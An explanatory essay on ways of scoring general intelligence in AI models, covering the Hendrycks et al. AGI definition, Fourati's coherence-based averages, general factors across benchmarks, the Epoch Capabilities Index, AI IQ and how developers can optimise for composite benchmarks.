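In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy of human abilities and choose to give each one 10 per cent of the total score.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
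|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The total scores depend much more on the weights. GPT-5 would score 78.5 per cent if mathematics counted for 30 per cent, reading and writing together for another 30, and the other eight domains for 5 each. It would score 44 per cent if storing memories counted for 30 per cent and the other nine domains shared the rest equally.

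The way abilities are divided into domains also affects how much each one counts. Memory takes up three of the ten equally weighted domains, while science counts for 2 per cent of the score, as one of five parts of general knowledge. Merging the storage and retrieval of long-term memories into one domain would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 61 per cent without changing any of its answers. Equal weights are a reasonable default, and Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to favour breadth, but a score of 57 per cent doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57 per cent of the way to general intelligence.

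Even the top of the scale is uncertain. The sample questions cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many well-educated adults couldn't answer both, so most of them would probably score below 100 per cent.

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. This may be partly because their definition is a list of tasks for people to assess by hand, with no fixed set of questions that a computer could mark.

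### Averages that penalise imbalance

A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score 90 per cent, even if the tenth were reasoning. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that strengths shouldn't make up for failures in this way. The definition caps mathematics at 10 per cent, even for a system with superhuman ability, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

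Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages:

M(p) = (average of sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here sᵢ is the score in domain i, from 0 to 1, and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. When p is −1 it is the harmonic mean, which the lowest scores dominate. These averages can rank the same two systems differently:

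| Scores in two domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The uneven system scores higher on the arithmetic mean and lower on the other two. To avoid picking one value of p, Fourati averages the results over all values from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58 per cent to 24 per cent and GPT-4's from 27 per cent to 7 per cent, though each model's domain scores are nearly the same as before.

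The new figures depend on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with one in a million. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. Replacing zeros with one in a thousand would double that and raise the final score from 24 to about 29 per cent. Nobody can say which replacement value is correct, because a score of zero doesn't show how far the system's ability falls below the easiest question.

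Fourati also points out that the new scores are close to results on hard benchmarks. GPT-5 got 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 got about 6 per cent on a difficult set of language puzzles. This is weak support for the new scores, because a benchmark percentage depends on how hard the questions are, and a slightly easier set of puzzles would have matched the old scores.

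The weak-link argument is better. People with poor working memory tend to reason less well, and a system that can't remember yesterday's instructions would struggle in most jobs. But how much the weakness matters depends on what tools the system can use. Krakauer compares testing a model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. A model that can save notes and search them later may do most jobs that need long-term memory, even if it scores zero without the notes.

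### A general factor among AI models

Weights can also come from data. If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, a statistician can extract a single factor from the scores, as psychologists extract the g factor from people's. Several researchers have found a strong one:

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation that the main factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
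| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer (2026) | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Krakauer says the typical figure for people is 40 to 60 per cent. He writes that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac thought their factor resembled acquired knowledge more than reasoning, and called it artificial general achievement.

These results partly answer Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's objection that nobody had shown that a machine's score on one test helps predict its performance on others. Among language models it evidently does, at least for the kinds of test that developers usually report.

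A combined score is less informative about performance on unusual tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) evaluated ten models on tests that psychologists use to study particular mental functions. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on ordinary benchmarks. But scores on one of the tests, pattern puzzles shown as pictures, had almost no correlation with the benchmark average.

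In another test, people and models had to find tokens hidden in boxes without needlessly reopening any box. Eleven people, working from memory, averaged 0.90 out of 1. The models could read a full record of their earlier moves, yet several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the picture came with a description in words. A factor extracted from ten mostly verbal benchmarks would reveal little of this weakness with pictures.

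### What could produce the factor

One possible cause is release date. In this made-up example, the two models from each year have opposite strengths:

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2025 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 2025 | 90 | 80 |

Across all four models, math and programming scores correlate at 0.95. Within each year, however, the model with the higher math score has the lower programming score. The overall correlation is high because both skills improved between 2023 and 2025.

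Krakauer checked for this by working out how fast scores on each benchmark had risen over time and subtracting that trend. The main factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all the correlations stayed positive. So models that score above the trend on one benchmark also tend to score above the trend on others.

Size could explain much of what is left. Two models released in the same month can differ greatly in number of parameters, and larger models usually do better at everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* finds that the dominant factor in a large public collection of results appears to be a proxy for size. The paper builds a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities influence scores with some measurement error. This statistical model fits better than one that ignores size, and the dominant factor disappears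 from it.

Most developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, so a model that learns more from this text may improve at law, chemistry and arithmetic together. Developers also prepare their models for the same well-known benchmarks.

The factor may still be real. If larger models are better at nearly everything, then size causes general ability, much as good schooling might in people. But a factor that mostly tracks size does little to help a developer choose between two models of the same size, and it doesn't show that the models have a single mechanism for solving problems.

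### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the main factor explains less of the variation among models than it used to, as developers have begun to specialise. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64 per cent among those released from September 2024. The last group contains only four models, too few for a statistical test. With four models, the main factor would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were meaningless. Between two earlier groups of seven models, compared on five benchmarks, the share fell less, from 92 to 77 per cent.

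Correlations also fall when models get close to a benchmark's ceiling, so lower correlations don't necessarily mean that the models have become more specialised.

Psychologists have had the same argument about people. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) reports Charles Spearman's finding that tests had an average correlation of 0.78 in a low-ability group but only 0.47 in a group of normal ability. Arthur Jensen pointed out that abler groups usually vary less in their scores. When researchers in a later experiment gave the abler group harder problems, the effect reversed. Hernández-Orallo looked for the effect in programs that play video games and in simple simulated agents, and didn't find it.

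Krakauer also concludes that gains in one skill come at the expense of another. After removing the main factor from the five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This negative average is not evidence of a trade-off, because the method would produce a similar one even without a trade-off. All five benchmarks count almost equally in the factor, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's own average score. A model's five remaining scores then add up to about zero, so when some are high, others have to be low. If the five scores are equally variable, their average correlation has to be −0.25. The pattern of correlations may still be informative, since competition mathematics and advanced science stayed positively correlated.

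### One system's generality

Like the g factor in people, the factor among models describes a population, not any one member. If every company released the same highly capable and versatile system, the scores wouldn't vary and there would be no factor to find. A group of models that all failed to read clocks could still produce a very strong factor.

Hernández-Orallo therefore proposed a measure for a single system. The system's success rate is plotted at each level of difficulty, and the area under the graph is its capability. The system's generality is high if it succeeds at nearly everything up to some level and fails at nearly everything beyond it, and low if its successes are scattered across levels.

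Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above, while another solves half the tasks at every level up to 10. Both have a capability of 5. Hernández-Orallo's formula for the spread of successes gives 0 for the first system and 5 for the second. Generality is 1 divided by the spread, so it is infinite for the first and 0.2 for the second.

This separates two qualities that an average mixes together, but it needs a difficulty rating for each task. Ratings based on human difficulty are awkward to use for machines. One critic quoted by VentureBeat complained that GPT-5.5 had reached the ceiling of a hard knowledge test but still failed half the questions on a test of reading clocks. The model's successes would look scattered if tasks were ranked by how hard humans find them, but might look orderly if they were ranked by how hard other models find them.

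### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, estimates difficulty from models' results. According to its *Overview*, its capabilities index combines 41 benchmarks using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different exams. If one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one, their results on the medium test make it possible to compare them.

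Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results together. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it.

For example, the benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML only 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 should score 72 per cent on ARC-AGI and 59 per cent on WeirdML. To raise its score from 20 to 80 per cent, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its own difficulty, while WeirdML can compare models across a wider range.

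The scale has no natural zero or maximum, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index can track progress for longer than any single benchmark could. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It also publishes an uncertainty range for each model. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6, but their ranges overlap, so o3's lead isn't certain.

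These margins cover uncertainty about where a model belongs on the scale, but not about whether the scale measures general intelligence. Epoch AI doesn't set the difficulties by hand, but it does choose the benchmarks, and says it looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. An index built from tests of drawing and conversation could rank the same models differently. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field, and that a model's score can shift slightly when new results for other models come in.

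### AI IQ and changing scales

The website AI IQ averages a model's scores in four kinds of reasoning: abstract, mathematical, programming and academic. Ryan Shea, the investor who created it, uses twelve benchmarks and converts each result to an IQ with curves he calibrated by hand. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported an IQ of about 136 for GPT-5.5, compared with about 75 for the best model of October 2023.

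The abstract category has two benchmarks, both versions of ARC-AGI, while the mathematical category has four. If benchmarks within a category count equally, each ARC test has twice the weight of each mathematics test. The curves that convert benchmark scores to IQ matter even more. Shea lowers the maximum IQ that a model can get from benchmarks that are easy or likely to be contaminated, which is sensible, but the site doesn't publish the exact calculations.

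Hand-drawn curves also can't show where a model ranks among people, which an IQ is supposed to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an IQ of about 131 on this site and 141 on TrackingAI's Mensa list. A person's scores on two tests can differ by that much, but each would be based on a comparison with people who had taken the same test.

Artificial Analysis, which supplied Haznitrama and colleagues' data, also publishes a composite score called the Intelligence Index. It updated the index to version 4.3 in September 2026. Such a revision can change a model's score even when the model has not changed, so scores are reliably comparable over time only within one version.

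### Does a composite resist optimisation?

Adding tests helps much less if they share the same faults. Suppose that each test correlates at 0.7 with intelligence, and compare tests whose errors are independent with tests whose errors correlate at 0.5:

| Number of tests | Correlation of the average with intelligence, independent errors | The same, with errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
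| 4 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 41 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

With shared errors, even an unlimited number of tests would not exceed 0.81. AI benchmarks probably share a good deal of error, since many of their questions appear in the same public text that models are trained on, and developers prepare models for the same formats. A strong general factor doesn't rule this out, because shared errors also make scores rise and fall together.

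Combining tests reduces the benefit of gaming any one of them, since raising one score from 40 to 90 per cent adds only 1.2 points to a plain average of 41 tests. But if all 41 are public, a developer can prepare its model for each one, and has most reason to start where points are easiest to gain. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make its index overrate their models, and sees some evidence that companies releasing open-weight models (ones anybody can download) do this more aggressively.

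Changing the average changes where a developer can most easily raise the total. Under the arithmetic mean, raising GPT-5's score for storing memories from 0 to 30 per cent would add 3 points to its total. Under the geometric mean, it would raise the total from 16 to about 55 per cent, which gives developers a good reason to work on the weakest ability. But because the floor is tiny, a memory score of just 1 per cent would already raise the total to about 39 per cent, and a developer might find a trick that scores 1 per cent much more easily than they could build a real memory.

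A test with broad coverage is a safer training target. A model trained on a test of eight geography questions learns only those eight answers, but one trained on fresh tasks in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains may become fairly capable, because the test omits fewer abilities that training could neglect. Their decision not to fix the questions therefore seems wise, although it makes scoring slow and assessors may disagree.

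A developer can also keep its tests private. An unofficial online page, *Epoch AI*, reports that Anthropic has its own version of the index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Outsiders can't check the internal ones, and Anthropic could still end up choosing models that happen to suit them.

An independent examiner could combine the two approaches by publishing most of the tests and keeping the rest hidden. If a model's results on the public tests predict a score of 72 per cent on a hidden test and it scores 40, its developer may have trained it for the public tests, or it may be weak in the hidden test's subject. The check works only if some developers haven't trained for the public tests, because the index estimates a test's difficulty from models' results. If every model's public scores were inflated, the hidden test would appear harder than it is.
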